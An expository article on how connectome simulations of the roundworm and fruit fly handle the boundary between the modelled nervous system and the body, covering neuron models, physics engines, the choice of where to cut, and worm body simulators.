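# How simulations of worms and flies handle the boundary between nervous system and body

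## What a connectome simulation contains and where it stops

A connectome is a map of a nervous system that shows which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. A connectome simulation is a computer model of that map in which activity in one neuron changes the activity of the neurons it connects to. Several groups have joined such a model to a simulated body. The body moves when the model's neurons fire, and its movements change the input to its simulated senses. Most of this work is on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, two of the very few animals with a complete connectome.

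Each of these simulations models only part of the animal. At some point the modelled wiring ends and something simpler takes over, such as a formula, a controller borrowed from robotics, or a firing rate set by hand. That point is the boundary, and the choice of where to put it is the cut. How much the cut matters depends on what the wiring can do by itself, which depends on what a connectome contains.

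### Neurons, the worm and the fly

A neuron receives signals from other cells and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends a spike (a brief electrical pulse) down its output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the spike releases a chemical called a transmitter that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely to fire (inhibition). At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current flows directly from one cell into the other.

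Sensory neurons, or afferents, carry signals from the body or the world into the central nervous system. Motor neurons drive muscles. Most of the cells between them are interneurons. The fly's response to sugar involves all three types. Sugar on the mouthparts activates taste neurons, which excite interneurons in the brain, and these excite a motor neuron called MN9. MN9 drives a muscle that lifts the proboscis so that the fly can feed.

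The adult hermaphrodite worm has 302 neurons. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* gives the usual breakdown: 279 in the main body network, 20 in the pharynx (the feeding organ) and 3 with no synapses onto any other neuron, with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions in all. More recent reconstructions, analysed by Emmons (2024) in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, extend the map to the 95 muscle cells of the body wall. They also cast doubt on the division of the worm's neurons into sensory, motor and interneurons, because almost every neuron both sends and receives synapses, has some sensory properties and makes contacts onto muscle.

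The fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. Its brain has about 140,000, and its ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, has about 20,000 (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*). The cord controls the legs and wings. Everything that passes between brain and cord goes through the neck, where Stürner, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons*, counted the fibres in three specimens. They found 1,315 to 1,347 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the cord, and 1,733 to 1,865 ascending neurons, which carry processed information back up. Another 535 to 611 sensory fibres run from the body straight to the brain. The neck is an obvious place to cut because it contains fewer than 4,000 of these fibres in total.

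The boundary between the fly's nervous system and its body is larger, with far more neurons leading in than out. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran a female connectome inside a simulated body. That connectome has 16,151 sensory neurons and 805 motor neurons. Besides motor neurons, which drive muscles, Bates and colleagues identified endocrine cells, which release hormones, and neurons that act on the gut and other organs. Simulated bodies mostly have nothing for these cells to act on.

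### What the map records and what it omits

To make a connectome, researchers slice a nervous system into thousands of thin sections and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each cell from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), an explainer on recent fly simulations, describes the result as a large, mostly empty table in which each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another. In the fly, software also predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images. The transmitter determines the sign of the neuron's connections, plus for excitation and minus for inhibition.

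Whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory is partly guesswork. Most later fly simulations descend from the model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). That model treats a neuron as inhibitory if software assigned GABA or glutamate to more than half of its output sites, and as excitatory otherwise. In flies, glutamate can excite or inhibit. When the researchers switched it to excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false positives in a test of which neurons trigger feeding rose from 1% to 16%.

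Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out in their review, *Connectomes*, that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional strength, and that a wiring diagram cannot specify how excitable each cell is, how its synapses change with experience, or the brain's chemical state. The worm's wiring diagram includes electrical synapses, but Shiu and colleagues left them out of their fly model because they could not identify any in the images they used.

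That last omission can stop a signal in simulation. The giant fibre is a descending neuron whose spike triggers the fly's emergency take-off, and in the living animal, electrical connections called gap junctions help couple it to the motor neuron for the jump. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, found only 13 chemical synapses on that route, 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In their simulation, the signal didn't reach the motor neuron until they added a connection by hand to represent the electrical one.

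Three projects had trouble simulating smell because of the excitatory local neurons in the antennal lobe, the first relay for odours in the fly's brain. In life, these neurons work at least partly through electrical coupling, and their connections swamp the odour signal when a model treats them as ordinary chemical synapses. In the model Asis (2026) describes in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, different odours activated almost the same set of relay neurons, with an average overlap of 0.961, where 1 means identical. Asis reversed the sign of 44 of the local neurons, which left the next stage too quiet, and then multiplied the connections into that stage by eight. Minnick and colleagues instead scaled the local neurons' output to 0.15 of its mapped value. Muñoz Arias deleted 354,359 of their synapses and corrected the sign of another neuron.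 All of these repairs make the odour signal usable, but nobody can tell from the map alone which is closest to the real fly.

Omitting neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, causes subtler errors. A cell type called Usnea matters for feeding in real flies, but it had no role in the model built by Shiu and colleagues. When they disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides in only those cells, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Usnea therefore probably acts through chemical signals that the map does not show. A model with fixed weights also lacks plasticity, the change in synapses that underlies memory. Asis had to write a learning rule and apply it to 18,674 connections before the simulated fly could learn to avoid an odour.

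### The neuron model

To turn the table of synapse counts into activity, a builder needs a rule for how one neuron responds to its inputs. Most whole-brain fly models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, leaks charge and spikes at a threshold. In the form that Shiu and colleagues published, each neuron $i$ has two quantities that change over time:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T_m}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

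Here $v_i$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane and $g_i$ is the input it is currently receiving. With no input, $v_i$ drifts back to the resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$ of −52 mV; this is the leak, and the membrane constant $T_m$ of 20 ms sets its pace. Input fades faster, with a synaptic constant $\tau$ of 5 ms. When $v_i$ reaches −45 mV the neuron spikes, returns to −52 mV and ignores everything for 2.2 ms. Its spike reaches the neurons downstream after a delay of 1.8 ms, and there it changes their input:

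$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + w_{ji}, \qquad w_{ji} = \pm\, n_{ji}\, W_{\text{syn}}$$

The number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is $n_{ji}$, and $W_{\text{syn}}$ is the effect of a single synapse, 0.275 mV. The transmitter determines the sign of the effect. The model uses the same constants for every neuron in the brain.

A spike that arrives through one synapse raises a resting neuron by about 0.04 mV at its peak, some 9 ms later, while the gap from rest to threshold is 7 mV. One isolated spike therefore has to come through roughly 160 synapses to fire its target. The giant fibre repair is consistent with this. The jump neuron fired at 19 Hz with a hand-made connection worth 104 synapses, and it followed the giant fibre spike for spike only when the connection was worth 208 or more. Steady input needs fewer synapses, since about 50 that are each active a hundred times a second hold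 the average input at threshold. Weak pathways stay silent in such a model. Minnick and colleagues found that every pathway they tested onto an identified neuron conducted at some strength of drive if it supplied at least 2% of that neuron's input, and that the seven which supplied 0.03% or less never did.

Shiu and colleagues took all the constants from earlier measurements and models except $W_{\text{syn}}$, which they set so that a strong sugar signal drove MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. Later projects mostly adjust $W_{\text{syn}}$ and keep the other constants. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), a version for a chip designed to run spiking networks, sets the resting potential to 0 and the threshold to 7 mV, which keeps the original gap between them. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*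 (2026) keeps the delay and the time constants but uses 1.5 mV per synapse, more than five times the original value. Muñoz Arias lowered the weight to 0.18 mV for a male connectome whose neurons receive two to three times as many synapses as those in the female one. The weight seems to reflect differences between datasets as well as any facts about flies.

The model does well for one so crude. Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of its predictions against experiments, and 91% agreed. Accuracy was still 85% with $W_{\text{syn}}$ 30% lower and 88% with it 30% higher. To test whether the wiring mattered, they also built null networks by randomly reassigning the connectome's connection weights. With a 100 Hz sugar signal, MN9 fired in every simulation of the real connectome but in only 1 of 100 shuffled copies. Most of these checks, though, tested which neurons respond or matter. Shiu and colleagues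 warn that the absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right, which is a concern for anyone who wants to attach a body, because a muscle's force depends on how fast its motor neuron fires.

### The loop through the body

*The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes two connected feedback loops, one between an animal's nervous system and its body and another between the body and its surroundings. A simulation that includes both runs as a closed loop, in which each movement changes the sensory input that shapes the next movement.

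Muñoz Arias builds the loop in the order a signal travels. When a push bends one leg, a simulated sensor reads the new joint angle. A rule called the sensory encoding converts that angle into firing rates for the sensory neurons that monitor the joint. Their spikes spread through the network until some reach motor neurons. A second rule, the motor readout, converts motor neuron spikes into movement, here through actuators, the simulated muscles or motors that apply a turning force at each joint. The body moves, the joint angle changes, and the sensor reads it again.

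How often the brain and body exchange signals limits what the network can control. Muñoz Arias's simulation reads the sensors every millisecond and updates the network every 0.1 ms. In Asis's learning experiments, the brain and body exchange signals every 100 ms. A walking fly takes about 11 steps a second, so a whole step passes between exchanges. The brain model can therefore speed up the legs or turn the fly, but it cannot control where each foot lands.

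The body itself runs in a physics engine, a program that computes how objects move under the forces acting on them. The simulated fly is a set of rigid segments with masses, connected by joints. OpenSim's *How Forward Dynamics Works*, part of the manual for a simulator of skeletons and muscles, sets out the central calculation, which is Newton's second law for a jointed body:

$$\ddot{q} = M(q)^{-1}\left[\tau + C(q,\dot{q}) + G(q) + F\right]$$

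The joint positions are $q$, and $M$ describes how the body's mass resists acceleration in its current posture. The bracket adds up the turning forces at the joints ($\tau$, not the synaptic constant above), the forces that arise from the motion itself ($C$), gravity ($G$) and anything else that pushes on the body ($F$). The engine uses the resulting acceleration of each joint to update speeds and positions over a tiny time step, then repeats the calculation.

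For a walking animal the hard part is $F$, because six feet are constantly landing, slipping and lifting off. The two fly bodies that Muñoz Arias used run on the physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). Its overview describes it as the first general-purpose engine to combine a description in terms of joints with modern methods that find contact forces by solving an optimisation problem. The results still depend on the step size. In one of Muñoz Arias's tests the fly drifted sideways because the time step, 0.1 ms, was too long for the calculation to settle. MuJoCo also cannot determine how much force a spike should produce.

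### Stopping early

A builder can stop copying biology at any link in this loop. It still has to close, so an engineered or trained component, called a stand-in, must do any job in the loop that the modelled wiring does not do.

Asis models the brain and stops at the neck. The hand-made parts include a formula that replaces the nose by converting odour strength into firing of the smell neurons, and another that replaces the nerve cord by converting the firing of descending neurons into a leg rhythm. The model has no pain sensors, so Asis delivers punishment by driving 12 dopamine neurons directly. Minnick and colleagues include the nerve cord up to the leg motor neurons, but still use a fixed rule to turn the firing of six groups of those neurons into a gait. Muñoz Arias let motor neuron spikes act on the individual joints, but the fly tipped over. The walking experiments therefore use a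 ready-made controller driven by three types of descending neuron, and the leg motor neurons have no effect on the walking. Including more of the real wiring did not remove the need for hand-made substitutes, and the project's register lists about 150 assumptions.

People who think about emulating a human brain, meaning modelling one person's brain faithfully enough to do what the original did, study these cases because they will face the same problem on a far larger scale. A brain modelled without its body still has optic nerves, auditory nerves and a connection to the spinal cord, so the modellers have to decide what signals arrive along each fibre and what happens to the signals that leave. If every input were set to zero, the model would be like a brain cut off from all its sense organs. The worm and fly projects have had to make these decisions explicitly for each group of fibres, and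 to publish at least some of what went wrong. However, they have not achieved this kind of emulation even at their smaller scale. Mineault states that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting a full loop from sensation to movement to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

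## Where to cut: the brain alone, the brain with its nerve cord, or the whole animal

Builders of fly simulations have mostly cut where their data ended. For years, each map covered either the brain or the nerve cord, because researchers had imaged the two separately. According to Bates and colleagues, earlier work had traced only a minority of the neck's descending and ascending neurons across the gap. A model built on either kind of map therefore stopped at the neck. Two maps that each cover the brain and cord of a single animal appeared in journals in 2026, so builders can now choose where to cut.

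### The brain alone

Shiu and colleagues built their model from all 127,400 proofread neurons in FlyWire, a map of an adult fly's brain. They began with feeding because the map contains the whole circuit, from the taste neurons that run directly into the brain to the motor neurons that run directly from it to the proboscis. Behaviours that use the legs or wings depend on descending neurons, which are incomplete in FlyWire.

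With their one tuned parameter set, they ran three simulated experiments on feeding. First they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons at different rates, which made 45 neurons fire at the weakest setting and 455 at the strongest. Next they stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons alone and found 47 that could make the proboscis motor neuron MN9 fire. Finally they silenced each of the 200 in turn during sugar stimulation. Silencing any one of 14 of those 47 neurons reduced MN9's firing by at least 20%.

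Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could make MN9 fire. The model did less well at predicting which types are necessary, identifying three of the five that experiments had found.

The largest new test was a screen of 106 cell types in the feeding region of the brain. Shiu and colleagues made each type light-sensitive in live flies, activated it with a laser and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted a response for 11 types, and 10 of them produced one. Of the 95 types for which it had predicted no response, 4 produced one. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting no response for every type would have been right about 87%, because only 14 produced one. The model's identification of 10 of those 14 with only one false positive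 is more informative. Excluding the screen lowers the model's accuracy across all its tests from 91% to 84%.

Some of the other predictions were less obvious. Researchers had suspected that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal. In live flies, activating Ir94e neurons likewise reduced proboscis extension to a dilute sugar solution (50 mM) but not to a concentrated one (1 M), whereas activating bitter neurons suppressed both. The model also predicted that the sugar and water pathways share 250 neurons, out of 377 for sugar and 391 for water. Of six neurons it predicted to be necessary for the response to water, five were necessary in live flies.

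As an independent check, Shiu and colleagues tested the model on antennal grooming. Stimulating 147 touch-sensitive neurons of the antenna in the model activated the same interneurons and descending neurons that earlier experiments had linked to grooming. Two groups of antennal neurons connect to an interneuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, but only the first group excited it strongly in the model. Synapse counts alone would not suggest this difference, but imaging in live flies confirmed it.

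Grooming also shows what a simulation loses when it leaves out everything below the neck. A fly cleans its antennae with its front legs, whose motor neurons are in the nerve cord. The simulation therefore ends with the firing of two types of descending neuron, aDN1 and aDN2, which earlier experiments had shown to be sufficient for grooming. It predicts that the brain sends the command, but it includes nothing that could carry the command out. Eon Systems, a company that has driven a simulated fly body from a brain-only map, had to link the brain to the body through a few hand-chosen descending neurons.

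The data also tend to be worst at the edge of a map. In nearly all their simulations, Shiu and colleagues stimulated taste neurons only on the left side because the reconstructions there were more complete. They attributed the difference to the difficulty of imaging and tracing neurons at the brain's periphery.

### The nerve cord alone

Pugliese, Chou and colleagues started with the nerve cord instead of the brain in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). A central pattern generator is a circuit that turns steady input into rhythmic output. Biologists had long believed that such circuits drive walking, but nobody had identified one that does so in any animal.

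Their main model covers only the part of a male fly's cord that controls the front legs. It has 4,604 neurons: 1,318 descending neurons, 144 leg motor neurons and 3,142 cord neurons that synapse onto motor neurons. Each neuron has a firing rate instead of individual spikes, partly because some neurons in the insect cord do not spike:

$$\tau_i \frac{dr_i}{dt} = \left[\, r_i^{\max} \tanh\!\left( \frac{a_i}{r_i^{\max}} \Big( I_i + b \sum_j w_{ji}\, r_j - \theta_i \Big) \right) \right]_+ - r_i$$

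The rate of neuron $i$ is $r_i$. Its input is any outside drive $I_i$ plus the rates of the neurons that connect to it, each multiplied by its synapse count $w_{ji}$ (negative for inhibition) and a common scaling factor $b$. The neuron responds once this input exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$. The gain $a_i$ sets how steeply the rate rises, $r_i^{\max}$ caps it, and the time constant $\tau_i$ sets how quickly it changes. The $+$ sign on the bracket means negative values become zero.

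A connectome does not record a neuron's threshold, gain, maximum firing rate or time constant. Pugliese and colleagues drew all four at random from plausible ranges for every neuron, then repeated each simulation with new values. They looked for results that held across the repeats, because those results could not depend on one lucky choice of values.

They applied a steady input to each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn. Only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. DNg100, which was already known to start forward walking in live flies, was among the best. To find the smallest circuit that could sustain the DNg100 rhythm, they silenced one neuron at a time and removed it permanently if the rhythm survived. Of 1,024 searches, 62% ended with the same three neurons.

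The three neurons, E1, E2 and I1, all lie in the region of the cord that controls the front left leg. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2. E2 excites I1, an inhibitory neuron that silences both E1 and E2 after a short delay. I1 then loses its input and falls silent, and the steady input from DNg100 starts the cycle again. A second map, from a female fly, gave a four-neuron circuit with the same E1 and E2 but a different inhibitory neuron, so the evidence is stronger for the excitatory neurons than for the inhibitory one.

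Decapitating a living fly makes the same cut, and the fly can still walk. Pugliese and colleagues used light to activate DNg100 in seven headless flies. The flies walked faster under stronger light, and they stepped more frequently at the strongest setting than at the weakest. The model had predicted that a stronger command would speed up the rhythm.

Unlike the model, the headless fly has legs that send signals back to the nerve cord. In the simulation, the muscles that swing one leg forward and backward alternated as they should, but the left and right legs had no consistent timing relative to each other. Missing feedback may be only part of the reason. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes experiments by Salil Bidaye's group in which headless flies walked on a slippery surface, hung in the air or had lost the ends of their legs. Three descending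 commands, including DNg100, still drove stepping in every condition. With the two commands other than DNg100, the flies seemed to need signals from their legs to coordinate all six. The group also traced neurons that cross the cord and inhibit the matching circuit on the other side, which could make the left and right legs alternate without feedback.

Muñoz Arias reran the rhythm model on both joined maps. An average of 5.25 of the six leg circuits oscillated in the male and 3 in the female, at 11 to 14 Hz, but again the legs did not coordinate. When the model used spiking neurons instead, at most 5% of 4,320 runs produced any rhythm. With a simulated body attached and leg sensors feeding back into the network, the two front legs alternated in 88 to 100% of runs. In these models, feedback from the legs produced front-leg coordination that the central wiring alone did not.

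### Maps that join brain and cord

The first of the two joined maps, BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), comes from a female fly. Bates and colleagues cut the tissue into 7,010 sections, and 155 people spent about 38.6 person-years correcting the computer's tracing. The second, MaleCNS, comes from a male. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents it as a seamless map of one animal's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announced the map's publication in September 2026, describes it as the largest brain map to date.

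These are the sizes of the networks that Muñoz Arias built from the two maps:

| | BANC | MaleCNS |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of the fly | female | male |
| Neurons | 155,858 | 166,700 |
| Synapses | 41.8 million | 124.2 million |
| Sensory neurons | 16,151 | 17,937 |
| Motor neurons | 805 | 815 |
| Sensory neurons per motor neuron | 20 | 22 |

The last three rows describe the boundary between nervous system and body, but they count only what is in the data. The boundary in a living fly is larger, because neither map includes the lamina, the outermost layer of the visual system, or the ganglion behind the fly's three simple eyes. BANC therefore lacks about 9,390 cells, including the R1–R6 photoreceptors of the compound eye. If all the missing cells were sensory, the female's count would rise to about 25,500.

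Even a map of the whole central nervous system ends at cut nerves, because the tissue was dissected out of the body. An insect's sensory neurons have their cell bodies in the body, and only their fibres enter the brain or cord. To prepare the BANC fly, Bates and colleagues removed its legs and proboscis so that the fixative could reach the nervous tissue, then took off the head capsule and the underside of the thorax and dissected out the brain and cord together. The images therefore show only the inner end of a sensory neuron's fibre, from the severed nerve inwards. The team found these fibres by locating each nerve at the edge of the tissue and checking that every fibre in it matched a traced segment.

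Motor neurons, by contrast, have their cell bodies inside the tissue, but their fibres are cut off before they reach the muscle, so Muñoz Arias had to take the pairing of motor neurons with muscles from other studies. A builder who cuts at the nerves is putting the model's boundary where the dissection already cut the animal.

### What a cut at the neck removes

BANC made it possible to measure how each part of the body connects to the rest through the nervous system. Bates and colleagues did this with a score they call influence. They imagine injecting a constant signal into a group of source neurons and letting it spread until every neuron's activity settles. In outline, the settled activities satisfy

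$$a_i = s_i + \sum_j \frac{n_{ji}}{N_i}\, a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $s_i$ is the injected signal (zero except in the sources), $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $N_i$ is the total number of synapses that neuron $i$ receives. A connection therefore counts for more if it makes up a larger share of the receiving neuron's input. The influence of the sources on neuron $i$ is the logarithm of $a_i$ plus a constant that keeps the scores from going negative. It falls steadily as the number of synaptic steps from the source increases. The calculation is cheap enough that the team ran it for all 24 billion or so pairs of neurons.

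They then grouped the sensory neurons and effector neurons by body part. Effector neurons are motor neurons, hormone-releasing cells and neurons that act on internal organs. Most groups of effector neurons received their strongest sensory influence from their own body part. For example, the strongest sensory influence on the motor neurons of the pharynx comes from the pharynx's own sensory neurons, which its movements in turn stimulate. The 14 same-part scores, one for each body part, were significantly higher than the 182 scores between different parts (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). The test statistic implies that the same-part score was higher in about 99.5% of all pairings of a same-part score with a different-part score.

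The result is strong but covers only anatomy. The score doesn't distinguish connections that excite from those that inhibit, so a high value could mean strong suppression. The body-part comparison ranks sensory sources only against one another, so it doesn't show how much they contribute relative to a rhythm circuit like the one Pugliese and colleagues found. Bates and colleagues write that the scores are no substitute for experiments. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist outside the project, calls for experimental tests of the loops. Researchers have already found mismatches between anatomical and functional maps in both flies and worms.

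*Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* analyzed a map of a male fly's nerve cord and found that over 75% of the neurons that synapse onto leg motor neurons are interneurons confined to a single leg's region. Each of the six leg regions has a similar set of about 1,200 neurons, and far fewer neurons connect the regions to each other.

The motor neurons of the fly's eyes, antennae, mouthparts and foregut are in the brain, while those of the legs, wings, halteres (balance organs), abdomen, reproductive organs and hindgut are in the cord. Bates and colleagues report that 33% of the cord's roughly 24,600 neurons are sensory and 3.4% are effectors. That is about 8,100 sensory neurons and 840 effector neurons, and those effectors make up about four-fifths of all the effectors in the animal. A brain-only model leaves out all of these neurons and the local circuits between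 them, so whatever replaces the cord has to do the work of those circuits as well as pass on commands.

Cutting at the neck also breaks longer loops between the brain and the nerve cord. Bates and colleagues traced one in which a descending neuron that triggers landing, DNp10, connects to circuits that extend the legs. An ascending neuron, AN06B002, receives input from leg sensors and is positioned to inhibit DNp10. That inhibition could stop the legs from extending further once they touch a surface. A brain-only model can include the landing command but not the leg-sensor feedback that could end it. Descending and ascending neurons also both make many of their output synapses in the brain and many in the cord, so neither type simply relays signals from one to the other.

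The neck seems a less convenient place to cut than its small number of fibres suggests. A brain-only model still needs input from the senses of the head, so its builder has to supply signals for about 10,000 sensory and ascending fibres and interpret about 1,500 outputs, most of them descending neurons. A model of the brain and cord together has more inputs, about 16,000, but fewer outputs, about 1,000. The brain-only model's outputs are also harder to interpret. A motor neuron drives a muscle, but only 9.3% of the descending and ascending neurons have a known function, and most descending neurons each influence several body parts at once.

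### Where the neck cut costs little

Feeding is the exception, at least when the sugar is on the mouthparts. Muñoz Arias first ran the FlyWire brain with a 100 Hz sugar signal, and MN9 fired at 66.5 Hz, close to the published 67.0 Hz. The same test on BANC gave a response about half as large. Within BANC, simulating the brain alone instead of the whole nervous system changed MN9's firing rate by less than 2 Hz at every strength of sugar signal.

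The choice of map affected this response far more than the choice of where to cut. The local-loop finding explains this, since the taste neurons of the mouthparts, the motor neurons of the proboscis and the two-step route between them are all in the brain.

However, this test was likely to show little effect from the cord. Neurons in this model are silent at rest, and only the sugar neurons received input, so cord neurons could fire only if the brain drove them. In a live fly, the legs and body constantly send signals up the neck. The comparison shows that the cord adds little to this reflex when the rest of the body sends no signals, but not how the cord would affect feeding in a hungry fly walking across its food.

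Real flies also extend the proboscis when their feet touch sugar, but in Muñoz Arias's simulations sugar on the feet never made the proboscis motor neuron MN9 fire, in either map that joined the brain and nerve cord. Taste signals from the legs need three or four steps to reach MN9, and the excitation arriving by three-step routes is 20 to 500 times weaker per cell than that from the mouthparts. Missing data are an unlikely explanation, because all of these leg neurons have outputs in the map. Restoring the cord gave the signal a physical route to MN9, but the signal still did not make MN9 fire in a model with fixed weights proportional to synapse counts.

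### What speaks for each cut

Data quality and testing both favor simulating the brain alone. FlyWire includes the lamina and the simple eyes' ganglion, which are missing from both maps that join the brain and nerve cord (BANC and MaleCNS), so it is the better starting point for vision. Its wiring is also more complete than BANC's. In FlyWire, 42% of synapses have an identified neuron on both sides, compared with 18% in BANC and about 40% in MaleCNS. Experiments on live flies have also tested the FlyWire model's predictions about feeding and grooming. A brain-only model suits questions about taste, smell, vision or the choice of an action, as long as the answer can be read from neurons inside the brain.

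A cord model is small enough to run thousands of times with different random parameters, so its builder can measure how much the unknown properties matter. It can also be compared with a real headless fly. However, the builder has to supply the commands that would normally come from the brain. Pugliese and colleagues used a constant input to one type of descending neuron, whereas a walking fly's brain presumably sends a changing mixture of commands through many types.

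Keeping the brain and cord together moves the boundary to the nerves, where a builder can give most inputs and outputs a physical meaning, such as the angle of a joint or the pull of a muscle. It also keeps the local loops and the loops through the neck, and all the neurons come from one animal. Rachel Wilson, one of the senior researchers behind BANC, told The Transmitter that earlier connectomes were "kind of a brain in a vat". The drawbacks are that the builder must imitate more senses and, at present, has poorer data for the eyes.

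A simulation can include the nerve cord without using it. Muñoz Arias's walking controller takes its commands from descending neurons and bypasses the leg motor neurons, so for walking the effective boundary is still at the neck.

A model of the whole animal would also have to include the muscles and sense organs, and neither of the fly maps that join the brain and nerve cord contains them. Whole-animal modelling has come closest in the worm, whose map includes the body-wall muscles.

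## A complete small case: simulating the worm and its body

Three projects have used the worm's map of neurons and muscles to simulate a whole moving animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer effort, began in 2011, followed by BAAIWorm in 2024 and modWorm in 2025. Each needed a body, a neuron model, a way to start the movement and a way for the body to affect the neurons in return, but they made different choices for nearly all of these.

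### Building the body

The simplest worm models have a body and no neurons. *Development of equation of motion deciphering locomotion including omega turns* treats the animal as a flat chain of rigid segments and applies Newton's laws to each, including friction from the surroundings. *Web-Based Interfaces for Virtual C. elegans Neuron Model Definition* describes how models of the worm's body went from two dimensions to three. One of the three-dimensional models is a row of rigid cylinders joined end to end.

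A real worm is an elastic tube filled with pressurised fluid. It has no rigid parts, and its muscles pull against the fluid's pressure. OpenWorm's early prototypes used only masses and springs. *DD003*, the design document for OpenWorm's body simulator, Sibernetic, says the developers gave these up because crawling needs the fluid (Palyanov and Khayrulin, 2026).

Sibernetic represents the worm and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles. Roughly 50,000 are liquid and fill the body cavity, 40,000 are elastic and form the body wall, and 10,000 mark the surfaces of the environment. (OpenWorm's *NeuroMechanical Modeling*, a project page, gives 30,000 elastic and 20,000 boundary particles instead.) The simulator estimates the density around each particle $i$ from its neighbours:

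$$\rho_i = \sum_j m_j\, W(r_{ij}, h)$$

Here $m_j$ is the mass of particle $j$, $r_{ij}$ is its distance from particle $i$, and $W$ is a weight that shrinks with distance and reaches zero at $h$. Where particles crowd together, pressure pushes them apart. The plain form lets the density fluctuate, which sends false pressure waves through the body. Before moving the particles, Sibernetic therefore predicts where they will go and corrects the pressures until the density is nearly constant, which usually takes three to seven rounds. Each step covers 20 millionths of a second, so ten seconds of crawling takes 500,000 steps.

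Spring-like bonds hold the elastic particles together. A muscle is a patch of body wall whose bonds stiffen when the muscle is active:

$$F = k\,(r - L_0), \qquad k(t) = k_0\,\big(1 + c\,A(t)\big)$$

The force $F$ depends on how far the bond's length $r$ exceeds its resting length $L_0$. The stiffness $k$ rises from its baseline $k_0$ with the muscle's activation $A(t)$, scaled by a constant $c$. A stiffer bond therefore pulls harder only if something, such as the internal fluid, is already stretching it. Sibernetic has 96 muscle units, in four rows of 24. The real worm has 95 body-wall muscles, and the extra unit keeps the rows equal.

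Palyanov and Khayrulin list these results for the body:

| | Simulated | Real worm |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling speed (mm/s) | 0.13–0.15 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Crawling frequency (Hz) | 0.36–0.37 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Crawling wavelength (mm) | 0.62–0.72 | 0.65 |
| Swimming speed (mm/s) | 0.26–0.41 | 0.29 ± 0.03 |
| Swimming frequency (Hz) | 1.76–1.83 | 1.74 ± 0.16 |
| Swimming wavelength (mm) | 0.43–0.47 | 0.46 |

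The agreement is good, but it concerns the body, and we can learn little from it about the nervous system. Gleeson, Alicea and colleagues explain in their 2021 progress poster, *The OpenWorm Project*, that travelling sine waves generated the muscle contractions for crawling. Whoever supplies the wave more or less decides its frequency, so speed is the better test, because the body and the fluid determine how far each wave carries the worm.

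Detailed physics also creates more opportunities for error. When OpenWorm ported Sibernetic to newer graphics hardware, one version calculated fluid forces and elastic forces in different units of length. This made the elastic forces about 287 times too weak, so elastic bodies flattened onto the floor. So far only the original version produces validated movement, and Palyanov and Khayrulin warn that hardware makers are dropping support for the software it runs on.

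BAAIWorm's body is a mesh of 3,341 tetrahedra with 96 muscles, which needs less computation and runs in real time at 30 frames a second. Its surroundings act only on its surface, as thrust and drag. Palyanov and Khayrulin consider this a fair approximation for an animal so small that viscosity dominates its movement, but the model leaves out internal fluid pressure. They propose adding this type of body to OpenWorm for quick tests while keeping the particle-based body as the default.

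The body in modWorm is simpler still. Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, adapted a model of eel-like swimmers that represents the body as a flat, flexible rod, which they divided into 24 segments. They paired the left and right muscles at each position, so the ventral muscles exert a single upward force on each segment and the dorsal muscles a single downward force. The equations that turn motor neuron output into muscle force also come from the eel model. The surrounding fluid appears only as resistance to motion.

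Even this rod reproduces one effect of the environment. With the same current into the same neurons, the simulated worm made S-shaped waves at a viscosity representing agar and C-shaped strokes at one representing water. Real worms change shape in a similar way when an experimenter adds a drop of water. But when Kim and colleagues varied viscosity and elasticity more widely, only particular combinations gave coherent movement. High viscosity stopped the wave partway down the body, and some of the softer bodies did not move at all.

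### Modelling the neurons

Most worm neurons do not spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and they release more transmitter as it rises. The leaky integrate-and-fire model used in most fly simulations is therefore a poor fit, and the worm projects mostly use other models.

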